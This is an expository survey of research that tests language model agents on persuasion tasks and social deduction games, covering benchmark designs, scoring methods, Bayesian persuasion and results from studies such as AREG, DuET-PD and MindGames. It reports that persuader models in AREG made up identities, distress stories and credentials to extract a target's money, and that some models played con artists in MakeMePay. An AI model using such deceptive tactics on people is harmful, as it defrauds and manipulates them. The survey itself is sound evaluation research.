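# Persuasion and Social Deduction Games as Tests of Strategic Behaviour in Language Model Agents

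## How a strategic conversation differs from a question with one answer

Researchers use persuasion tasks and social deduction games to study strategic behaviour in language model agents. Strategic behaviour means choosing what to say or do in light of what others know, want and will probably do in return. In this field, an agent is a language model set up to act repeatedly in a task, along with any memory and tools it is given. A counterpart is any other party whose responses the agent must deal with but does not control, whether a program, another model or a person.

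In a persuasion task, a persuader tries to change a target's belief or choice. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of talking someone into a vegan diet. It helps to know whether the person cares about animals, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking, because different arguments may persuade different people.

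In a social deduction game, players hold secret roles, and a minority who know each other's roles deceive a majority who do not. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition for language model agents, held at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, that included one such game, the six-player Secret Mafia. The mafia secretly pick victims at night, and by day everyone talks and votes to remove a suspect. A villager with a correct suspicion still has to persuade the others, and a mafia player has to persuade them while sounding like a villager.

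### From accuracy to expected reward

Most tests of language models are static, with a fixed set of questions that have known answers. Each answer is scored separately, and the overall score is an average. A model's answer to one question does not change the next question.

In a multi-turn task, what the agent says now changes what it faces next. The MINDGAMES arena runs on a simple loop. A simulator keeps the state of the game, including the hidden parts, and shows the acting agent a text description of what that agent may see. The agent replies with a message or move, the simulator updates the state, and the reward comes only at the end. One cannot mark the individual replies against a key, so the thing to evaluate is the agent's whole way of playing. The technical word is policy: a rule, possibly with some randomness in it, that leads from everything the agent has seen so far to its next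 message or move. Write *p* for the agent's policy, *q* for the policies of all the others, and *R* for the final reward. The value of the agent's play is then

V(p, q) = E[R | p, q]

where E stands for the average over everything left to chance, such as the deal of the roles. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of how researchers test social reasoning in language models, start from the same quantity: the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward given what the others do, so it changes when they change. Rock, Paper, Scissors makes this plain. Count a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The policy "always play Paper" is worth +1 a round against someone who always plays Rock, 0 against someone who plays at random, and −1 against someone who always plays Scissors. There is no further fact about how good it is in general, unless one first says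 which opponents to average over. The same goes for a claim that an agent persuades 60% of its targets or wins 60% of its games. Such a figure can go up because the agent got better or because its counterparts got worse.

In a game of Mafia, two players, Ana and Ben, each claim to be the detective, a villager who can secretly check other players' roles, and each accuses the other of lying. A model could have to judge their claims as a player in the game or in a quiz. The quiz gives the model a transcript and asks which of them is lying. There is one right answer, a random guess is right half the time, and the transcript stays the same whatever the model answers.

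An agent playing the game can ask Ana and Ben whom they checked on the first night, and keep its own suspicion quiet until both have committed to an answer. It can also accuse Ben at once. Then Ben knows whom he has to discredit, Ana can stop explaining herself, and a third player may wonder why the agent accused him so quickly. If Ben is honest, he will probably get defensive, which will look like guilt. The agent's actions therefore partly shape the evidence it sees in the next round. The agent also gets no reward just for identifying the liar. The reward depends on how the others vote, so the agent can be right and still lose, or be wrong and win because the mafia made a mistake.

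Even without an adversary, spreading a task over several turns can lower a model's performance. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation (2025)* tested 15 models on six kinds of writing and coding-style tasks, once with the full instruction at the start and once with the details spread over a conversation. Performance fell by 39% on average, so single-turn scores were a poor guide to performance in conversation. The models tended to guess early at what the user wanted, then rely on that guess. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a loss of underlying capability, and their method for closing that gap recovers much of the lost performance.

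### How mistakes add up

Suppose an agent has a 3% chance per turn of making a ruinous mistake, such as a mafia player revealing who his partner is or a persuader mentioning the one fact that sends the target to a rival option. The chance of getting through 20 turns without one is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so the agent ruins about 46% of its games. With a 1% chance per turn, it ruins about 18%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for how errors compound over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *a*, then *t* steps all succeed with probability *a* to the power *t*, which drops to a level *s* after about ln(s)/ln(a) steps. An agent that is 97% reliable per turn has a 50% chance of success after about 23 turns, while one that is 99% reliable reaches that level after about 69. Small gains in per-turn reliability therefore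 let an agent sustain much longer conversations, an effect that a test of single answers will not reveal.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and never repaired, and neither assumption holds very well. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers attached to a list of words, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones, though models trained to reason at length before answering mostly avoided this. *Beyond pass@1 (2026)*, a study of 23,392 agent runs, found that one model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. The formula predicts 33% on tasks about four times as long, and the model managed 22.2%. But the three models that held up best still succeeded on at least 79% of the longest tasks. The survey *The Horizon Gap (2026)* treats independent compounding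 as a baseline for comparison, not a law, and describes a split between runs that go fine and runs that go completely wrong.

Derailed runs often had a way back. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original fault typically came early, at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. (A language model did the tracing, so the percentages are best read as rough.)

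All of this evidence comes from tasks without an opponent. In a strategic conversation, recovering from a mistake depends partly on the other party. A friendly target may ask what the persuader meant, while a Mafia opponent will repeat the mistake to the whole table. The 46% figure therefore gives a sense of scale but is not a forecast for any particular game.

### The false-belief test and its rewordings

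Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, wants and intentions to others in order to understand or predict what they do. The best-known test of it in psychology is the false-belief test. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, someone moves it to a box. The person being tested must then say where Sally will look for it. Anyone who answers "in the basket" seems to have distinguished Sally's belief from where the marble really is.

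Language models came to do well on false-belief tests. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models (2026)*, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief stories, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed a few words in Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still gave chocolate 95%. In other versions, it gave chocolate 98% when Sam could not read, and 97% when a friend she believed had told her to ignore the label. In a version of the Sally story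 with a cat, the model predicted that the man who moved the cat would think it was in the old place.

Ullman argues that these failures matter even if a model's average score is high. If a machine gets a hundred small products right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, the failure is evidence that it never had the general procedure for multiplying. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) offers a narrower explanation for the transparent bag failures. Models often missed the everyday inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it, which is a gap in common sense but not necessarily in reasoning about minds.

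Newer models do better than GPT-3.5. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on Ullman's principles and tested a group of models that included GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. With reasoning switched on, these three all earned full marks on the new version of the transparent-bag story, and Claude earned full marks on every other variation except two. Both exceptions were based on the moved-object story. One used see-through containers, and the other placed the object *on* things instead of *in* them. GPT-5 earned half marks on the see-through version, and every other score on the two was zero. De Haan and colleagues suspect that one has to picture the scene to notice that the person coming back would simply see the object. They may be right, but Claude's reasoning summary on one of these items labelled it a "classic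 false belief task" and gave the classic answer, as it also would if it were matching a familiar plot. The experiment had only about one story per variation, so it cannot settle which explanation is correct.

### Predicting a character and acting on someone

The false-belief test has a second problem, which better wording does not fix. Moore and colleagues point out that the test-taker only observes Sally, a character in a story, and can pass by applying the rule of thumb "people look for things where they last saw them", without understanding how beliefs produce behaviour.

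An experiment by Riemer and colleagues gives the clearest example of a model predicting an opponent well but failing to act on the prediction. They had language models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. When the researchers separately prompted Llama-2 70B for the opponent's next move, it was right 96.8% of the time. Yet its own play fell 0.97 points a round short of the best possible result, about as bad as choosing at random. Had it acted on its predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.05. Riemer and colleagues call the predicting "literal" theory of mind and the adapting "functional" theory of mind; *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* classes the difference as a "knowing-doing gap". The experiment used open models that are now several generations old, so it establishes that the two abilities can separate but is weak evidence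 about whether they still do.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, checked that on newer models, with matched items. In the question form, a model read a story and answered questions about who believed what. In the acting form, it received the beliefs as a goal ("Liam believes Ava is in the break room", when she is not) and had to bring them about by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. A model passed an item only if it got every part right. On the 440 items that involved a false belief, the pass rates work out as follows:

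| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

For three of the four models, doing well on the questions did not carry over to acting well. GPT-5 had no such gap, and it also beat a sample of 40 people on the acting version. Still, it passed 74 items only by acting and 62 only as questions, so its answers were a poor guide to which situations it could handle by acting. The characters also went wherever they were told without refusing or asking why, and the model never had to work out what any of them wanted.

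Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, had already argued that psychology's long focus on prediction neglected how people use their understanding of minds to change them, as when someone works out how to cheer up a friend who has been stuck in traffic. Moore and colleagues call this capacity planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of another's beliefs and wants to choose what to say or do to them. A persuader with such a model can compare possible messages before sending one, by predicting how each would change the target's beliefs and what the target would then choose. *Planning with Theory of Mind* contrasts this with simpler substitutes, such as relying on a statistical record of what people tend to do or repeating whatever got a good reaction last time. These substitutes can work very well in familiar situations, so success alone does not show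 whether an agent used a causal model or a substitute.

### Four meanings of "anticipating a counterpart"

The phrase covers at least four abilities, and an agent may have some without the others. The vegan-diet conversation can illustrate each of them.

**Prediction** is forecasting a response: if the conversation turns to animal welfare, this target will shrug. The false-belief test measures prediction and nothing else.

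**Influence** is choosing words or actions that change the other party's response. The persuader stops arguing about animal welfare and offers three quick recipes because it expects them to remove the target's real objection. The acting items of Slater and colleagues require influencing characters who always comply.

**Inquiry** means first finding out what one needs to know. A persuader that does not know whether the target cooks should ask before arguing, which requires noticing that it does not know. Moore and colleagues built their hidden-preference persuasion game around this requirement, so the persuader must learn what the target knows and values before deciding which facts to disclose.

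**Allowing for being modelled** means taking into account that the counterpart is forming a view of the agent. A target who hears only advantages may start to discount them, so a persuader who expects this will admit a drawback early. Players in social deduction games have to allow for this constantly, because everyone is trying to work out what the others' words reveal. Being modelled also changes what counts as good play in Rock, Paper, Scissors, the simplest game above. Playing Paper every round is perfect against an opponent who always plays Rock, but an opponent who keeps track of the agent's moves will soon switch to Scissors.

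## How a persuasion task is set up and scored

OpenAI reported results on two persuasion games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, in the 2024 system card (a published safety report) for its o1 model. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, later ran adapted versions of both on fifteen models. In their MakeMePay, the persuader plays a con artist and the target is another model with $100. The two talk for up to ten turns, and the persuader's score is the average number of dollars it gets. In MakeMeSay, the persuader knows a secret codeword and wins if the target says it before the persuader does and then fails to identify it as the codeword. If the word were "violin", the persuader might ask about the last concert the target enjoyed.

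Some newer models refuse to play. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and OpenAI's own GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, so the games now partly measure whether a model is willing to manipulate. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked near the bottom on both games, though it was among the top two on four of their five tests of honest persuasion.

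The same comparison included a test in which models had to write paragraphs supporting false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model, so a very persuasive model can still get a low score. Developers can measure ability separately from willingness by testing a model before its final safety training, which outside researchers usually cannot do.

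Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine published tests, and seven different models came first on at least one. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two rankings was only 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the five most advanced models, it was zero. The disagreement came partly from refusals and partly from differences in the tasks, so a claim that one model is more persuasive than another means little without a description of the task.

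### The parts of a persuasion task

The designer first chooses what the persuader will try to do, such as change the target's belief or get its money. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had one model try to win another over to a contested opinion or a piece of misinformation. The DuET-PD test, from *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), uses multiple-choice questions, which have right answers, so one can tell whether the target should have changed its mind. In the Adversarial Resource Extraction Game, introduced in *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026), the persuader tries to get the target's $100. The money is imaginary, but giving it away at least goes against the target's instructions, whereas a model loses nothing by saying it has changed its opinion.

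The designer also decides what each side knows. In AREG, the persuader cannot see how much money the target has left. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives every target a profile, with details such as occupation and speaking style, and hides it from the persuader. The persuader has to learn about the target by asking questions or reading its replies closely. If it gets the whole profile at the start, it no longer has to find this information, only use it.

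The target can be a program, a model or a person. If it is a program with fixed rules, as in Moore and colleagues' hidden-preference persuasion game, the designer can work out exactly which messages will succeed. A model can respond to anything the persuader says, and researchers can run thousands of conversations cheaply, but nobody has specified what would persuade it. Trials on people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as exposing them to a skilled con artist.

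If the target is a model, the choice of model can affect the persuader's score. In three of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues collected, the original researchers had each model persuade a copy of itself. A model that is hard to persuade would then look like a bad persuader. Dementaviciute and colleagues avoided this by using GPT-4.1 mini as the target for every persuader.

Turn limits range from a single message to about fifteen exchanges. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that the limit makes a large difference. DeepSeek-R1 moved its targets by an average of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale with one message, and by 1.27 points over three rounds. With extra turns, a persuader can respond to the target's objections or just keep pressuring the target, and the final score does not distinguish between the two.

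Finally, the designer needs a measure of success. Bozdag and colleagues have the target rate its agreement with the claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support), then divide the change by the largest change possible in that direction. A move from 2 to 4 covers two of the three available points and scores 0.67, while a move from 4 to 5 covers the only available point and scores 1. The division keeps a persuader from scoring badly just because its targets already mostly agreed, but it also means that a smaller move can score higher than a larger one, as in this example.

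The target may also say it agrees merely to be agreeable. A choice or a payment is more definite, but someone still has to decide what happened. In AREG a third model, the arbiter, reads each reply and counts only explicit, immediate and unconditional payments. "Here is $20" counts, but a promise to pay later does not. Sakhawat and Sadab checked 45 games by hand and found no errors. Han and colleagues give their judge model the harder job of rating, on a nine-point scale, how far the persuader influenced the target.

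| Test | What the target might change | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay | Whether to give away $100 | Up to 10 turns | Dollars given |
| MakeMeSay | Nothing; it must say a codeword unawares | 15 rounds | Share of games won |
| Persuade Me if You Can | Agreement with a claim | Several turns | Change in stated agreement, adjusted for the starting point |
| Cheng and You | Support for a claim | 1 or 3 rounds | Change on a seven-point scale |
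| AREG | Whether to give away $100 | Up to 10 turns | Share of the money given |
| DuET-PD | Answer to a multiple-choice question | 3 prewritten appeals | Share of answers changed |
| Ψ-Bench | An opinion, an outlook or a response to a request | 3 rounds | Judge's rating |

### Bayesian persuasion

The scores above don't show how close a persuader came to the best possible result. If a target gives away $40, a perfect persuader might have got $90, or perhaps nobody could have got more than $45. Economists can calculate the best possible result in a model called Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

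The judge initially puts the probability that the defendant is guilty at 0.3, and will convict if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose what kind of investigation to run, but he must report the result truthfully, whatever it is. The judge knows how the investigation works.

With no investigation, the judge never convicts. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts exactly the guilty defendants, or 30% of the total. But the prosecutor can do better with a deliberately imprecise investigation. If the defendant is guilty, it always gives an incriminating result. If he is innocent, it gives an incriminating result with probability 3/7 and clears him otherwise. Then

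P(incriminating) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty | incriminating) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

An incriminating result is just enough evidence for the judge to convict, so he convicts 60% of the time. Half of the people he convicts are innocent. He knows this, and he is still applying his rule correctly to the evidence he has.

No investigation can make the judge convict more than 60% of the time. His possible beliefs after the investigation, weighted by how likely each is, must average 0.3, because he can't expect in advance that the evidence will raise or lower his belief on average. If he convicts with probability *c*, his average belief is at least 0.5*c*, since his belief is at least 0.5 whenever he convicts. Therefore 0.5*c* ≤ 0.3, and *c* ≤ 0.6.

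The general method is to plot the persuader's payoff against the target's belief, then draw the lowest concave curve that never goes below the plot. The height of that curve at the target's starting belief is the highest expected payoff the persuader can achieve. In the example, the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 and above. The curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

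The judge's starting belief therefore determines how much the prosecutor can gain. If the judge had started at 0.1, the prosecutor could have won convictions at most 20% of the time. If he had started at 0.6, he would have convicted without any investigation, so running one could not have helped the prosecutor.

The prosecutor's commitment to report the result is essential. If he could change the report after seeing the result, he would always report an incriminating one, and the judge would learn to ignore him.

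### From the theory to a test

Cheng and You took 475 claims from four collections of human arguments, including Reddit's "Change My View" forum. One model argued for the claim, and another, Llama-3.1-8B, chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The gain is how far the target moved toward the persuader's side. These are the average gains for four of the seven persuaders:

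| Persuader | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Even the best persuader covered only about a fifth of the distance between the two ends of the scale. Cheng and You also looked for patterns the theory predicts. Gains were generally larger when the target's initial confidence in the claim was medium to high. This fits the theory reasonably well, though the theory also predicts that gains shrink once the target is convinced.

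Evidence for strategic timing is weaker. In multi-round versions of the theory, a persuader may do best by releasing information gradually. Cheng and You used the similarity between a persuader's messages as a stand-in for how it disclosed information. The larger models' messages became less alike as the conversation went on, and Cheng and You interpreted this as adaptive disclosure. But a persuader that simply moved to a new argument every turn would produce the same pattern.

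Unlike the prosecutor in the example, the persuader does not commit in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. A political opinion also has no true answer with a known probability, as the defendant's guilt does. The gains can therefore be used to compare persuaders with one another, but a gain of 1.27 does not show how close DeepSeek-R1 came to the best possible persuasion.

### Persuading and resisting

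A model can be either the persuader or the target in a persuasion task. Resistance is a target's ability to withstand persuasion it should not yield to, and a model that persuades well may not resist well. Bozdag and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive, both about 30% more effective than Claude 3 Haiku, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama-3.3-70B. OpenAI's o4-mini did well in both roles.

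*AREG*, which Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim (2026) presented at a workshop, tests the two abilities in a tournament. Each of eight models played every other model five times in each role, for 280 games. The target's instructions describe a "savvy consumer" who has just won $100 in a lottery. The persuader's instructions describe a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, because models tend to refuse when told to act as scammers. *AREG* reports that persuaders still made up identities, stories of distress and credentials to get the money.

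Every model has one rating for persuading and one for resisting. Both are Elo ratings, which go up when a player does better than the existing ratings predict. For the persuader,

new rating = old rating + 24 × (S − E[S])

where S is the share of the $100 it got and E[S] is the share that the two players' ratings predicted. A persuader that gets $50 when the ratings predicted $30 gains 24 × 0.2 = 4.8 points.

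The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.33. The best persuader, DeepSeek V3.2, was fifth at resisting, and the best resister, GPT-5.2, was fifth at persuading. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that the abilities are largely independent, but eight models are too few to establish this. The correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.42), and a standard approximation gives a 95% range from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the data are also compatible with a strong positive relationship. The persuasion ratings were also close together, with only three points between fourth and sixth place.

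Every model's resistance rating was higher than its persuasion rating, which Sakhawat and Sadab call a systematic defensive advantage. Even so, their published results imply that the target paid something in 200 of the 280 games. GPT-5.2 kept the full $100 in 66% of its games as the target, and Mixtral 8x7B did so in 6%.

Targets made 57.5% of their payments within the first three turns, and those that had paid nothing by turn five rarely paid later. Persuaders that obtained three or more separate payments got 61.4% of the money on average, against 22.2% for those that made a single request. Sakhawat and Sadab take this as evidence that asking in small steps works better. The comparison has a serious problem, because a persuader can obtain three payments only if the target keeps paying, so the incremental group is selected for success. Testing whether small requests cause larger totals would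 require randomly assigning persuaders to ask in small steps or all at once.

Targets that asked for verification, for example by requesting credentials, tended to keep more money (a correlation of 0.38 with success), while those that refused outright tended to keep slightly less (−0.14). Asking for proof may put the persuader in a difficult position. But targets under heavier pressure may also refuse more often, which would make refusal look ineffective even if it helped.

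### When the target ought to change its mind

A good target should change its answer when the persuader is right, so a test that rewards only resistance would give the top score to a model that never changes its answer. DuET-PD measures both resistance to misleading appeals and acceptance of valid corrections. Tan and colleagues first ask a model a multiple-choice question. If it answers correctly, they give it three misleading appeals in a row, and if it answers incorrectly, they give it three valid corrections. All of these messages are written in advance, so they do not respond to what the model says. After each one, the researchers ask the question again but leave that exchange out of the conversation, so the model does not see its earlier answers to these checks.

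On questions of professional and academic knowledge, GPT-4o gave up 51% of its correct answers under misleading pressure and accepted 85% of valid corrections. Tan and colleagues highlight its 27% accuracy after the misleading appeals, but that is a share of all the questions, and GPT-4o had answered only 56% of them correctly to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 99% of corrections, but it also gave up 97% of its correct answers, because it agrees with almost anything.

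Across seven open models, simply repeating that another answer was correct overturned 76% of right answers, and adding evidence or logic did not increase that rate. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, repetition overturned 32% of right answers, and adding evidence raised this to 41%. A high persuasion rate against the open models therefore does not necessarily mean that the persuader found a good argument.

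GPT-4o had the opposite fault on safety questions, where it gave up only 12% of its correct answers but accepted only 26% of valid corrections. Tan and colleagues produced a more extreme case by training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of rejecting false appeals. This reduced the share of correct safety answers it gave up from 94% to under 1%, but also reduced the share of corrections it accepted from 72% to 1%. When they added examples of accepting good corrections, the model gave up 14% of its correct answers and accepted 70% of corrections.

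### Whether simulated targets respond like people

A simulated target may yield or resist in ways that a person would not. This is a problem when researchers use one to draw conclusions about how well a model would persuade people. DuET-PD avoids the problem because it tests the target model itself. AREG's results are also directly relevant to agents that will negotiate with other agents.

In Cheng and You's results, a persuader's score varied widely with the target. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points against Llama-3.1-8B, 0.71 against Qwen2.5-7B and 1.48 against Mistral-7B. Even Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller persuader, gained 1.21 points against Mistral-7B with one message and 1.34 over three rounds, both higher than DeepSeek-R1's figures against Llama-3.1-8B. Because the targets respond so differently, they cannot all be good substitutes for the same population of people.

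Cheng and You had 45 people assess 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B. The assessors judged that the target generally changed its mind in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount, which is some evidence that it was not behaving absurdly. But people can find a change of mind reasonable even if they would not have changed their own, and Cheng and You did not run this check on Mistral-7B, which was more easily persuaded. Bozdag and colleagues also report that their automated measurements agree with human assessments. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that, across the field, automated scores match human judgements well when they rate arguments, but less consistently when they measure changes in belief or behaviour.

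Ψ-Bench gives each target a personality to make it more realistic. The benchmark has 500 debates based on "Change My View" discussions, 90 psychological consultations and 100 everyday requests, such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-V3.2 is both the target and the judge. GPT-5.1 did best of ten persuaders, with an average rating of 5.8 out of 9 for its effect on the target, while Qwen3-8B got 4.1. Most models scored higher for the quality of their conversation than for its effect.

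When Han and colleagues showed the persuaders the target's profile, the effect ratings rose by 18% on average. DeepSeek-V3.2's rating as a persuader rose from 4.5 to 5.3 with the correct profile but only to 4.6 with an irrelevant one, so the content of the profile mattered. The models could evidently use information about the target that they had failed to obtain on their own. However, some of the gain may occur only in simulation, because the simulated target has the profile in its instructions and may respond more readily to an argument that echoes it than a real person with that profile would.

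Han and colleagues tested the realism of their targets on human debates in which the original poster had recorded whether a reply changed their view. They measured how often the judge rated a successful conversation above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 50%. The judge scored 96% on the real conversations. When a simulated target wrote the final reply in place of the person, the score fell to 67% with a profile and 61% without one. Even with a profile, the simulated target was a poor guide to whether that particular person had been persuaded.

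In a second check, five people wrote profiles of themselves and had 50 conversations with one fixed persuader. Simulated versions of them then debated the same topics with the same persuader. The average effect ratings were close, at 4.9 for the people and 4.8 for the simulations, but the ratings correlated at only 0.45 across conversations. Han and colleagues see this as support for using simulated targets as a scalable proxy. The result does suggest that the simulated targets are about as persuadable as people on average, at least for this small group. But a test with only one persuader cannot show whether simulated targets would rank several persuaders in the same order as people would.

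Dementaviciute and colleagues checked whether the rankings of persuaders change when a different model plays the target. They reran two tests on a small number of items with Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of GPT-4.1 mini, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. This agreement is fairly good, but both targets are models and could differ from people in the same ways. Changing the target's personality had a larger effect. In a test of persuading someone to eat less meat, GPT-4.1 mini played one person who was easy to persuade and another who was hard, and the two rankings of persuaders correlated at −0.30. Some of this may be noise, because each persuader had only 40 conversations with each personality, but there was no sign that the models best at persuading the easy target were also best at persuading the hard one.

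## Testing whether a persuader plans around what the target believes

A persuader can often succeed without learning anything about the target, either by using an argument that works on most people or because the target gives in to anyone who keeps pushing. Moore and colleagues designed their hidden-preference persuasion game, MindGames (unrelated to the MINDGAMES arena), to rule out both possibilities. The persuader wins by telling the target certain facts and withholding others, and the right facts depend on what the target knows and values. The game is therefore meant to test planning theory of mind. Moore and colleagues tested people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

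### The rules and a worked example

The two players discuss three proposals, and at the end the target chooses one. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, while the target knows only five. The persuader wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and it scores a proposal by adding 1 for every effect that suits its values and subtracting 1 for every effect that goes against them. Facts it does not know count as zero.

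A computer search generated games that meet three conditions. If the target learns nothing new, it chooses a proposal the persuader does not want. If it learns all four missing facts, it chooses a different proposal the persuader does not want either. If it learns only two particular facts, it chooses the persuader's proposal.

In the example that Moore and colleagues give, the topic is AI policy and the attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader wants proposal A, and the target, who likes all three attributes, starts out preferring C. The target does not know that A increases speed, that C decreases safety, or that B increases both speed and trust. Suppose, to complete the example, that the target already knows C increases speed and that the other four effects are zero. The scores then change as follows:

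| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (a tie) |
| A increases speed; C decreases safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Praising A is not enough, because it only brings A level with C, and the automated target in the first experiment keeps its earlier choice in a tie. Telling the target everything fails too, because B is the best proposal for this target. The persuader cannot take a fact back, so it can lose the game with a careless opening message.

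The test has two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader sees the target's values and the facts the target already has. In the hidden version, the persuader sees neither and has to ask.

Once the persuader knows the target's values, it can follow a simple rule of disclosing everything the target will like about the wanted proposal, everything it will dislike about the other two, and nothing else. This works whenever any selection of facts would, because it raises the wanted proposal's score and lowers the others' as far as true facts can. Repeating something the target already knows does no harm, so the persuader in the hidden version needs to ask only about the target's values, although Moore and colleagues say it must also ask about the target's knowledge. The hidden version is therefore easier than it looks, and a persuader could win it by following the rule without imagining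 how the target would react.

Since the target picks one of three proposals, one might expect a persuader who knows nothing to win a third of the time. The true figure is much lower. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two tip the target toward the wrong proposal and five make no difference. If the persuader discloses *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, then

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

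The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that the remaining disclosures include both necessary ones. The result peaks at 7.5% when *n* = 6. Moore and colleagues used a rounder 10% as the chance level in their first experiment and 7.5% in the other two.

### Against a program

In the first experiment, the target is a bot. GPT-4o labels each incoming message by whether it discloses facts, asks what the bot knows or asks what the bot values. The bot then sends a scripted reply that repeats the facts or answers the question. If a message does none of these, the bot replies that it is "a perfectly rational agent" and will choose the best proposal given what it knows. The bot never volunteers information, and the eloquence of a message does not affect it.

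The data on people come from the first paper on the game, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 124 people played up to five games each, with eight messages per game, and earned a dollar for every success. The games covered five topics, including development on the Moon and whether a school should stop serving meat. The comparison with o3 uses about 200 games for each kind of persuader in each version.

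When the target bot's mental state was hidden, people won 29% of their games and o3 won 6%, which was no better than chance. When it was revealed, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. This shows that o3 could work out which facts to disclose when it was told the target's values.

In the hidden version, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. By the formula above, a persuader that disclosed five facts at random would win about 7% of the time, so o3's result is about what one would expect if it chose facts without regard to the target's values. Its question count overstates how much it tried to learn about the target, because it also asked 3.3 questions per game in the revealed version, where it already had all the answers.

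In one published hidden game on AI policy, o3 argued for A before asking what the bot valued. Its first message said that A would speed up development and raise public trust, that B would slow development and that C would reduce trust. It didn't ask whether the bot counted speed and trust as benefits until its fourth message. The bot disliked both, so all four facts in the first message had counted against A. o3 then tried to argue that faster progress would end a dangerous period sooner, and later claimed that the effect on safety was about three times as large as the other effects. The game doesn't assign sizes to effects, and the bot ignored the claim. In a game about education, a successful human persuader used the first two messages to ask what the bot was choosing and what it liked.

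OpenAI's earlier model o1-preview did the same in the 2025 experiments, disclosing about 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to about 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models' success rate stayed about the same however many messages they sent.

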